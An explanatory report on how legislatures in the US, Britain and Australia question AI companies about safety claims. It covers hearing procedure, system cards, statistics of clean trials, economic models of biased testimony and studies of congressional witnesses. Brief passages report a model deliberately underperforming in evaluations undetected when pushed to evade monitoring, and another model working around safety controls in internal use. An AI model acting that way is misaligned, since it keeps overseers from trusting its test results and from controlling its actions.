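# How legislatures get technical advice on frontier AI, and whether their hearings test safety claims

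## What is missing when legislators question an AI company about safety?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models and also run many of the tests of how dangerous they are. Legislators in the United States, Britain and Australia have to decide what rules, if any, should apply to the technology, and they inform themselves partly by questioning company executives at public committee hearings. The executives often make safety claims, which are statements that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps some risk low. They usually support these claims with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Most legislators know less than the witness about how these tests work, and they have not seen the full results.

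### How a hearing works

A hearing is a session at which a committee takes testimony from witnesses and questions them, normally in public and on the record. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), by Congress's research staff, the Congressional Research Service, reserves the term "oversight hearing" for reviews of the executive branch. Strictly speaking, then, an AI company appears either at a legislative hearing, where the committee gathers information for a possible bill, or at an investigative one, which usually involves an allegation of wrongdoing. The Lugar Center's *Category Descriptions*, written for an index of congressional oversight, includes a class called "private sector oversight", which is closer to what most people mean by "oversight hearing". Witnesses at investigative hearings are more likely to appear under subpoena and under oath, while most Senate committees rarely swear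 in witnesses at legislative hearings.

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) sets out the Senate's routine. The witness files written testimony at least a day ahead, summarizes it aloud and then takes questions, which committee staff have often drafted. Senators commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some chairs call on them in order of arrival. Several committees limit each senator's time, in some cases to five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn.

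The five-minute limit applies to every committee in the House of Representatives and affects what a member can find out. A question, a long answer and one follow-up can use up the time, and the next member usually comes from the other party and may have another subject in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a committee can vote to extend questioning by giving chosen members up to an hour, shared equally between the parties, or by letting its staff question a witness for up to an hour in total.

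The majority party largely controls who testifies. In the House, the minority can insist on its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, but the majority still decides when that day falls and how it runs (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

A British select committee works more slowly and more collectively. It is a group of members of Parliament, and the best-known committees each examine the spending, administration and policy of one government department. They have no standing role in supervising private companies. An AI company comes before one of them because the committee has opened an inquiry into a subject in its department's field. Committees choose these subjects themselves, according to the House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence*. Lincoln Policy Hub's *Engaging with Parliament* (2021), a university guide for researchers, describes the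 usual process. The committee calls for written evidence, holds a series of oral sessions with a small proportion of those who submitted it, tends to hear the responsible minister last, and then agrees a report.

The committee decides together whom to invite. Its staff write a briefing paper for each session, sometimes with suggested questions, and the members agree who will ask what. UK Parliament's *Witnesses and oral evidence*, a guide for MPs, adds that questioning is meant to get evidence from witnesses, and that members should keep their own views for the report. Committees can get training in questioning if they want it. This arrangement lets one member stay with a topic and lets a committee put one witness's answer to another some weeks later, but it does not help an MP who doesn't know that a particular test result exists.

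### What companies publish about safety

There is a good deal to read before a hearing. Most of it falls under two headings, safety frameworks and system cards.

A safety framework is a company's policy on the worst risks. It sets out which dangers the company watches for, what level of capability counts as dangerous, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. By severe harm, OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's equivalent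 is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A system card reports the tests that a company ran on a particular model and is released with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a typical recent one. The two names refer to the same model. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is a version with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports that cover all its models.

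California law now requires some of this. Under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, certain developers must publish a framework and must post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

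The companies still write the thresholds and can change them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. System cards also change, so a member who quotes one at a hearing would do well to give its date. For example, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and added a note to the model's card on September 22 because it had updated some of the alignment evaluations.

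### Three gaps

Hearings are sometimes weak because legislators don't understand technology, but that is only one of three separate problems.

The knowledge gap is what legislators do not understand about the technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that congressional aides come to him because "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no other direction. AI companies fill much of this gap with their own briefings.

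The access gap is the information that a company holds and legislators cannot see, however well they understand the technology. In the September card, Anthropic reports that three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them plan a catastrophic attack. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. The third expert may have set harder problems, used the model less skillfully, or judged it correctly. The conversations would help settle this, but they are understandably not public, given the subject. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to redact or summarize what it discloses, to protect intellectual property or safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this clause, scored OpenAI's framework at 53% for transparency.

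The capacity gap is a lack of staff with time to prepare questions and follow up on the answers. The September card is more than 200 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these documents for readers who want the detail, and even he glossed over whatever had changed little since the three similar cards before it (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). An aide with a hearing next week and four other subjects to cover will read less than he did. Congress has also let its expertise decline. The House science committee's staff shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023).

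These gaps need different remedies. A former AI researcher hired by a committee could explain the September card to members and spot its weak points, but she still could not read the chemists' conversations. If the company handed over every test record, the committee would still need someone who could interpret them. Five extra generalist staff could get through the published material and chase late replies, but they might still miss that a test was too easy.

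Access can also widen without reaching the legislature. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site work by the outside organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff can now examine things that outsiders could not before, but senators still have to rely on what the assessors publish.

### One safety claim, worked through

An executive might tell a committee, "We tested the model before release and it stayed below our danger threshold." Even if this hypothetical statement were true, the committee would learn very little from it. To judge it, members would need to know who set the threshold, which version of the model the testers used and with which safeguards, how hard they tried, how many trials they ran, who saw the results, and what result would have stopped the release.

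The company set the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders approves the descriptions of each danger and recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. "Our threshold" may also be one of several. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, and the upper one if it can substitute for the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold and judges that it falls short of the upper. An executive who had the upper threshold in mind could truthfully make the invented claim about this model, and a member who had never heard of the lower one would not think to ask about it.

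It can also be unclear which version of a model a company tested. Companies save snapshots of a model during training, and a test of one snapshot is only indirect evidence about another. In the September card, Anthropic introduces its findings by stating that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier snapshot and that participants in the expert exercises generally used an earlier one too. The first statement may cover less than it seems to. Asking the company one short question would clear this up.

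Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get out of it, while testing with them off shows what it could do for someone who had found a way past them. The second is usually more important to know for a dangerous capability. A low score with safeguards on may only mean that the model refused to answer. For this reason, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards, in part of its biological testing, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

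A test reveals only what the testers manage to draw out, so the result depends on their effort. In one Anthropic exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. That is a serious test, but a well-funded group of attackers could spend months. A model may also perform below its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Further testing can also change the conclusion. OpenAI at first thought that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did.

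When a company bases a safety claim on a test, a committee should want to know whether the company or an independent evaluator ran it. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September model in-house. METR, an independent evaluator, tested how far the model could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own.

The last thing missing is what result would have stopped the release. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released with more safeguards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards to match. Astra reached that level, and OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger protections. This may be consistent with the policy, if the safeguards were ready. But a witness who talks only about thresholds has not told the committee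 what would lead the company to cancel a launch.

A single document, called a safety case, could in principle answer all of this. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, OpenAI said it was still working towards them.

### What fifty clean trials prove

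The number of trials deserves its own calculation, because "we found no failures" sounds much stronger than it often is.

Say the testers ran 50 trials and the model did the dangerous thing in none of them. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, the share of such trials in which the model would do it over the long run. If the trials are independent, the chance of 50 clean ones in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. The usual 95% standard rules out any value of $p$ that would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. Setting $(1-p)^{50}=0.05$ gives

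$$p = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So a spotless record in 50 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.8%. Across a million uses of the kind tested, that would be about 58,000 failures. A clean record shrinks this figure only as fast as the number of trials grows:

| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
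|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The 5.8% is an upper limit, and the true failure rate could be zero. But a model that fails once in a hundred tries would also get through 50 trials without a failure about 60% of the time, so the clean run is weak evidence that the rate is zero rather than 1%.

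The calculation also makes the test look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Fifty rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to fifty. Real attackers look for a request that works and then repeat it, so their requests are not a representative sample. However, most of a model's million daily uses are ordinary tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets, and the 58,000 figure does not apply to them.

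A small percentage of a large sample can also represent many incidents. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of cases, which could still mean nearly 100 incidents per million. When a test produces a score, the number of runs matters most if the result is close to a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one virology task for which Anthropic had set the threshold for notable capability at 0.80. That 0.01 difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score varies from run to run.

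### A scale for questions

Some questions to a witness could not bring out facts like these, whatever the answer. The five-step scale below separates them from questions that could. It is this reference's own scale, not an established measure.

| Step | The question asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinion or prediction | "Do you believe this model is safe?" |
| 2 | A promise | "Will you commit to testing every model before release?" |
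| 3 | A description of practice | "How do you test for biological risks?" |
| 4 | Evidence: method, threshold, result | "With safeguards off, what did the model score, and what score would have crossed your threshold?" |
| 5 | Material that others can check | "Will you give the test records, and the same version of the model, to a tester we choose?" |

Questions at steps 4 and 5 are probing questions. Only the boundary between steps 3 and 4 takes some judgment. "Did you test it with the safeguards off?" is at step 3, because it is about practice and "yes" is a complete answer. A question about the test's results belongs at step 4.

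The scale applies only to the question, not the reply. A witness can refuse a request at step 5, and an executive asked for an opinion occasionally volunteers a useful number. Questions at the lower steps are still useful, since a later committee can hold the company to a promise made on the record, but they cannot show that a claim is wrong.

A step-4 question depends on the committee's own preparation, because someone has to know that a version without safeguards exists and have read enough of the card to see what is missing. Step 5 addresses the access gap directly and requires the company's cooperation or some power to compel it. The hearing format makes both steps harder. A House member who tried to establish all seven facts about the invented claim in five minutes would have about 43 seconds for each, including the answer, which is one reason members also send written questions afterwards.

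Few members could write questions at the top of the scale unaided, but they can get help from four sources. Industry testimony comes from the people who know the systems best and have the most to lose from a damaging answer. A parliamentary technology office writes studies and briefings for the legislature, as the Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress from 1972 until its abolition in the 1990s. A government AI safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models directly, but it is part of the executive, not Parliament. Expert staff, either permanent or on temporary postings often funded by an outside body, work in the legislature's own offices and can help a member prepare the next question.

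## When can a committee learn from a witness who has a stake in the answer?

An executive who testifies about an AI model's safety usually knows more about it than the committee does, and also wants the committee to reach a particular conclusion. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with investors, managers and political leaders in mind. Their economic models leave out most of what happens in a hearing, but they show fairly precisely how much a listener can believe and what would let the listener believe more.

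### When talk is free

Most of this work goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models one informed speaker and one listener with a decision to make. In the standard example, applied to a hearing, a number between 0 and 1, which economists call the state, describes how safe an AI model is, and 1 is the safest. The witness knows the number. The committee knows only that every value is equally likely, and it wants its estimate to be as close to the truth as possible. The witness wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount $b$, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the committee's estimate and the estimate that side wants. The testimony is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the witness can say anything without penalty and the committee can't check it.

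This witness is biased but does not want the committee to believe the model is perfectly safe regardless of the truth, perhaps because a badly misled committee would retaliate after an accident. A witness who did want that would give the same reassurance in every case, so the committee would learn nothing.

Even a mild bias rules out precise answers. Suppose $b$ is 0.1. If the committee believed exact figures, a witness who knew that the number was 0.5 would say 0.6. Once the committee learned to subtract 0.1, the witness would start adding 0.2, and before long the committee could learn nothing from the figures.

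The committee can still learn something from a vague answer. Suppose the witness says only "low" or "high", and the committee takes "low" to mean below 0.3 and "high" to mean above it. The committee's best estimates are then the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A witness who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 wants the committee to estimate 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so either word serves equally well. For any smaller number the witness does better with "low", and for any larger one with "high". The witness therefore has no reason to lie, so the committee can believe the answer. But the committee learns only whether the number is above or below 0.3, and at this level of bias it cannot learn more.

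The general rule comes from the same balancing. If $a_n$ is the boundary between one band of values and the next, the condition that the witness is indifferent there, as Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, restate it, works out to

$$a_{n+1}-a_n=(a_n-a_{n-1})+4b$$

Each band is therefore wider than the one below it by $4b$. Even if the lowest band has almost no width, $N$ bands take up at least $4b(1+2+\dots+(N-1))$, or $2N(N-1)b$, and they have to fit between 0 and 1. The largest number of distinct messages that the committee can believe is thus the largest $N$ for which

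$$2N(N-1)b<1$$

| Bias $b$ | Messages the committee can believe | What it learns | Typical error in its estimate (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | Whether the state is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | Whether the state is below or above 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nothing | 0.29 |

These are best cases, because a committee can always ignore the witness, and a witness who expects to be ignored has no reason to say anything useful. The underlying theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct version in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021).

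The bands widen toward the reassuring end. At a bias of 0.1, "high" covers 70% of the range and "low" only 30%, so the committee learns more from an admission than from a reassurance. This matches common sense about statements against interest. The result is harder to apply to AI companies, because the model assumes that the committee knows the size and direction of the bias. A company that warns a committee about its AI system's dangerous abilities may be making an admission against its interest, or it may be advertising a powerful product to investors who are also watching.

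Real testimony is not entirely cheap talk, because a witness who knowingly lies to Congress risks prosecution. But that risk applies mainly to statements of fact that someone could later prove false, and "I believe our model is safe" is hardly such a statement. Questions at steps 1 and 2 of the five-step scale elicit opinions and promises, which are close to pure cheap talk. Questions at step 3 elicit descriptions of practice, which are somewhat better because a former employee might contradict them.

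### When the committee can check the evidence

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second family of models, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began independently in 1981. In these models, the witness can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The result is completely different from that of cheap talk, even when the witness wants the committee to think the AI system is as safe as possible.

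Suppose a company has a test result between 0 and 1 and can either show it or withhold it. If the committee assumed that a silent company had an average result of 0.5, every company with a better result would show it. Silence would then mean a result below 0.5, and the committee would lower its estimate to 0.25. Companies with results between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by showing theirs, which would lower the estimate again. This continues until only a company with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by disclosing. Because the committee reads silence as bad news, almost every company discloses without any legal duty to do so.

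Committees can't rely on companies to volunteer bad results when silence could have an innocent explanation, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and there is a one-in-four chance that a company never ran the test and can't prove this. A company that scores below one-third does best to keep quiet. Half of the silent companies have no result, and their models' safety averages one-half. The other half are hiding results that average one-sixth. The committee's best estimate for a silent company is therefore one-third, so a company gains by showing a higher result or hiding a lower one. The untested companies suffer, since the committee rates them at one-third when their average is one-half.

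More generally, if $u$ is the chance that the company has no result, the cutoff below which it hides one is

$$\frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}$$

Even if only one company in a hundred lacked a result, the rest could still hide the worst 9% of theirs, because the committee couldn't be sure that a silent company had a result to disclose.

The access gap creates this doubt. A committee that reads a system card sees the evaluations the company chose to include, and usually has no list of the others. It cannot tell whether the company never tested for something or tested and disliked the result. Companies can also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Anthropic has good reason to keep its chemistry experts' conversations private, and no sensible committee would treat that as an admission of a problem. The more often a company can truthfully cite safety or trade secrets, the less a committee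 can infer from a refusal to disclose.

Members can address this before they see any results. If a company had to list every evaluation it ran on a model, without the scores, a missing score would become suspicious again. Members could ask a witness, "Which evaluations did you run that are not in the system card?" This is only a step-3 question, and the witness may honestly not know. But a false answer would be a false statement of fact, and there would be evidence of it inside the company.

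The disclosure argument also depends on the committee being able to judge the evidence it receives. A member who cannot tell an easy test from a hard one will give a company as much credit for passing the easy one as the hard one, so the company has less reason to disclose good evidence.

### What a second witness adds

A committee that distrusts one witness can call another. Krishna and Morgan studied the case in which two experts both know the truth and the second hears the first before speaking. If both want to push the listener in the same direction, the listener learns no more from the pair than from the less biased expert alone. If they want to push in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extremists, but if only one is an extremist, that one must speak first. Two opposed experts can reveal the truth over part of the range of possible answers, though never all of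 it, even when each would have revealed nothing alone.

A panel of three AI companies that all hope for light regulation may be a better use of a committee's time than this account implies, because the companies are also rivals and their interests conflict over whose safeguards work better. A member who asked one lab's executive about a competitor's tests might learn something that neither company would volunteer about its own.

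Pairing a company with a critic, as the London hearing of October 2026 did with its opposing panels, comes closer to the favorable case. But Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the truth, and a critic from a university or campaign group has usually seen no more of the company's test records than the committee has. Such a critic can identify weaknesses in the published evidence but cannot contradict claims about unpublished evidence. A former employee or an outside evaluator with model access could dispute those claims, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement.

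In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for hearing witnesses from opposing sides. In their model, nobody knows the facts at the start, and finding them takes work. An investigator asked to look into both sides may find strong evidence for each, and the two cancel out. The committee then does what it would have done if the investigator had found nothing, so a reward tied to its decision gives the investigator little reason to look hard. Two advocates who each gain when their own side wins both have a reason to search. By this argument, a critic needs enough time and motivation to read a 200-page system card looking for the weak test, but doesn't need to know the truth beforehand.

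### Why a legislature would train its own experts

In the cheap-talk model, a less biased adviser can give a more precise answer, so a legislature gains from having advisers whose aims are close to its own. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel used this idea in 1987 to explain why legislatures have specialized committees. As Zelizer (2018) summarizes the later literature in *Legislating while Learning*, individual legislators have no incentive to become experts and no credible way to share what they learn. A legislature can fix this by giving committees special rights, for example by limiting how far other members may amend their bills. Committee members then have a reason to become experts, and the full chamber accepts bills tilted somewhat toward the committee's preferences in return for better information.

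Moreno de Barreda (2010) found in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that giving the listener independent information can make an expert's messages less informative. A plausible reason is that a listener with other information reacts less to what the expert says, which makes exaggeration safer. A committee with good staff may therefore get vaguer answers from executives. But the result concerns cheap talk, which the listener can't verify, and staff can also help members ask for test records, which someone can check.

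### Do members want to learn?

All of these models assume that the listener is trying to find out the truth. Legislators at a hearing may instead be grandstanding, which the political scientist Ju Yeon Park tried to measure in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021). Park counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a position on policy, or was a question meant to embarrass a witness. The opposite was a factual description or a genuine request for information or expert opinion.

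Park asked 169 online workers, who had passed a screening test, to compare paragraphs from hearings in pairs and pick the one that grandstanded more. They made 30,000 comparisons among 3,000 paragraphs. Park then trained a statistical model on their choices and used it to score 1,026,677 statements by members in 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs kept out of the training, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with scores based on the workers' choices, which is decent, but any single score is still quite noisy.

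Members grandstanded more when they had less power to legislate. The same person's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when control of the House and the presidency was divided, and about 1.3 points higher when one party held both. These shifts are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points from one two-year Congress to another. Park also compared 564 members who sat on both a powerful committee, such as the one that writes tax law, and an ordinary one, leaving out chairs because they dominate lawmaking on the powerful committees. The rest averaged 47.9 on the powerful committees and 45.4 on the ordinary ones. Across all committees, statements by chairs scored more than four points below those of other members.

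Members therefore seem to ask for information when they can use it. That is bad for AI hearings as long as few of the members present can expect to pass a bill. The topic may also encourage grandstanding. *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. This suggests that a hearing on whether frontier AI is dangerous will draw more of it than one on what a testing law should require.

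Voters may reward grandstanding. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), Park found that a one-point rise in a member's grandstanding score was associated with a 0.07 percentage point higher vote share at the next election, after accounting for differences between members that stay fixed over time. A member's effectiveness as a lawmaker had no detectable link with vote share. Political action committees, which channel donations from organized interests, showed the reverse pattern and gave more to effective lawmakers. The link between grandstanding and votes was strongest in hearings where many members spoke, which Park used as a measure of attention, and turned negative in those where the fewest spoke. Park calls these findings correlational, and they became mixed when she allowed each member a separate trend over time.

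The research doesn't estimate how much questioning is for show, because Park's score only ranks statements against one another. A question can also be both grandstanding and probing. For example, "Why won't you give us the test records?" might embarrass a witness and still be the most useful question of the day.

### What happened when someone briefed legislators

Adam Zelizer's experiments come closer to directly testing whether advice changes what legislators do. The first took place in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state with part-time legislators and few staff. A staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs, gave 76 legislators short private briefings. Each briefing covered a bill's cost, the problem it addressed and the changes it would make to the law. Zelizer gave the briefings in person, according to the Niskanen Center's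 *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with him.

Each legislator received briefings on four of 16 veterans' bills, chosen at random. This produced 1,216 legislator-bill pairs, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators publicly signed on as supporters in 13.5% of the pairs with a briefing and 8.1% of those without, a relative increase of more than 60%. The effect was about the same for bills that reached a floor vote, which everyone presumably knew about, as for those that did not, so the briefings did more than alert legislators to bills they had overlooked.

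One bill had a serious drafting error when the briefings took place. Legislators who had heard about the error were 16 percentage points less likely to sign on to the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the mistake by then. This is the closest the study comes to an example of catching a false claim, but it is based on one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, and the statistical support is weak.

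*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment conducted the next year, in which the caucus staffer briefed some legislators and a citizen advocate gave the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good relationships in the legislature, and both met legislators face to face. Support rose by more than ten percentage points among the staffer's legislators, or by four after adjusting for two popular bills that had by chance come up more often in the staffer's briefings. The advocate had no detectable effect. Professional lobbyists also had no detectable effect in three further experiments in a Northern state, although those experiments relied on emails and letters and measured support by counting supportive tweets.

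This is consistent with the cheap-talk model, which predicts that listeners will discount the same facts when they come from someone with an obvious cause. But Camp and colleagues compared one staffer, assigned to 29 legislators, with one advocate, assigned to 24, and the two may have differed in manner or standing as well as in bias. The outcome was also support for a bill, which is a rather indirect measure of whether anyone learned something true.

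This setting was an easier test of briefings than AI would be, for two reasons. No registered lobbyist in the state represented veterans, so the staffer had almost no competition, and a veterans' scholarship is easier to explain in one page than a biological evaluation. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would shift US senators on a prominent issue. However, Zelizer (2019) later reported in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that changing one legislator's mind can lead colleagues to change theirs, so a committee may not need every member to be well informed.

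### The case against relying on expertise

Some critics think this argument starts from the wrong premise. They say legislators are there to decide how much risk the public should bear, who should bear it and what they should get in return, which no test result can settle. Parliaments regulate medicines even though few of their members could interpret a drug trial. If legislators come to believe they must understand a technology before governing it, they will turn to the people who understand it best, who work for the companies.

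*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It cites Schneider's (2024) argument that industry gains undue influence from the belief that only people who fully understand a technology can regulate it. Leach found senators repeating three ideas that industry witnesses also promoted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' qualifications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems "aren't yet capable" of such things. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses".

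The examples are telling, but they don't show that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses. Both senators could have read them in a newspaper. Leach also claims that AI models copy rather than learn. That is hard to defend in late 2026, but the argument about influence doesn't depend on it.

The cheap-talk model gives the critics some unexpected support. At a bias of 0.1, the committee's typical error after hearing the witness is 0.18. If it let the witness decide, the error would always be exactly 0.1. A legislature that cared only about technical accuracy, and trusted that the bias was small, would do better to let the industry regulate itself. Respect for knowledge can easily become a case for handing over the decision in this way, but that case fails if the bias is large or unknown.

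The critics are right that values should settle what to do, but legislators also need to know the facts. A member who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and a member who would accept none both need to know whether the company's tests could have detected a chance of one in a hundred. Without independent advice, both will rely on the witness for that fact, so refusing to hire experts does not reduce the company's influence.

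Zelizer's results also suggest that advice need not replace a legislator's own judgment. The briefings most affected members who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, and did little to win over the rest. They made members better able to act on their existing views. They also added some polarization, which a legislature hoping for consensus on AI might not welcome.

Schneider's worry is strongest when each member feels obliged to understand the technology before speaking, and weaker when the member can call on an adviser who is not paid by an AI company. A question at step 5 requires the least expertise, because a member can ask a company to let an independent tester examine its language model without knowing how the model works.

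## Who testifies to the US Congress about AI, and do members' questions test safety claims?

A congressional committee gets its public technical advice from the witnesses it invites, and the chair has the last word on most invitations. The longest record of those choices comes from Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*. They collected 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. (Park is the political scientist who measured grandstanding.)

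The three researchers classified witnesses by employer, because a committee can easily see who someone works for and often can't tell what they believe. They compiled more than a million names of organizations from sources such as lobbying registers and lists of donors' employers, gave each organization one of 18 types, and matched the witnesses to the list partly by computer and partly by hand. Only about 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. The 18 types fall into nine groups:

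| Group | Share of witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 25.0% | Department of Defense |
| Business | 17.0% | Ford, Chamber of Commerce |
| State and local government, including schools | 11.6% | Mayors, school superintendents |
| Congress itself | 9.8% | Congressional Budget Office |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | Veterans of Foreign Wars |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | MIT |
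| Nonprofits | 7.5% | Environmental Defense Fund |
| Labor unions | 2.3% | AFL-CIO |
| Others | 8.9% | Judges, lawyers, private citizens |

The mix of witnesses depends on what the committee is trying to do and on which party holds power. When there is no bill yet, committees invite more officials and people from think tanks and universities. Ban and colleagues found that these witnesses can supply more "analytical" information, which roughly means testimony about how a policy would work, as opposed to who supports it. Once they are discussing a specific bill, committees turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose testimony helps show how the bill would affect people and build a case for it. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, committees hear from more agency officials. When control is divided, they replace some of those officials with academics,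 think-tank researchers and witnesses from within Congress.

The finding most relevant to AI concerns 1995, when a new Republican majority cut Congress's internal resources and closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Ban and colleagues compared how committees that had relied most on Congress's own information changed relative to the others, to exclude anything that affected all committees equally. The committees that lost their in-house advice invited far fewer outside scientists, rather than more to make up for the loss. A plausible explanation is that Congress needs people on its own staff who know a field well enough to work out whom to call. If so, a lack of in-house expertise affects the choice of witnesses as well as the questions. However, the majority made other cuts in the same period, and it is hard to separate the effects of each.

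### Six Senate hearings on AI

The data end in 2018, before Congress held hearings on frontier AI. Leach covers the start of the period when it did, studying six Judiciary subcommittee hearings called "Oversight of AI". They ran to 15 hours in total, on topics from licensing rules to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach made a table of the witnesses, then sorted passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes and wrote memos on recurring beliefs.

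Tech industry witnesses made up between 38% and 52% of the people listed in Leach's appendix, a large share but hardly the overwhelming one described in the abstract. The appendix lists 21 people. Eight have "tech industry" as their only label, and three more, the researchers Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, have it alongside a second label. The paper's text puts the figure at ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the appendix.

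Even the eight had different interests. Only two, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies whose main business was building frontier models. Three others ran companies that sold tools for making or detecting synthetic media, and a law against deepfakes might well have brought customers to the companies selling detection tools.

Under the Ban classification, which also counts media companies and trade associations as business, about 12 of the 21 witnesses (57%) came from business, compared with 17% over the six-decade record. None came from a federal agency, compared with the usual one in four. Some of this difference is expected, since many hearings are held to question agencies about their work. Still, the senators did not hear from anyone in government who had examined the new technology.

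Leach mainly argues that senators adopted the industry's beliefs about AI's benefits, its inevitability and American leadership. The order of the hearings weakens some of the evidence. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, four months before Dally. Senator Chris Coons also spoke about AI and American values at the first hearing. Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, whom Leach quotes as an example of the industry's position, didn't warn against the Chinese model until the fifth. Blumenthal's line about curing cancer does come after Altman's, and it remains the best example of a senator dropping a witness's qualification. Leach treats Senator Dick Durbin as a parallel case, but Durbin qualified his claims, speaking of AI's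 "potential" and of what companies "could" do with it.

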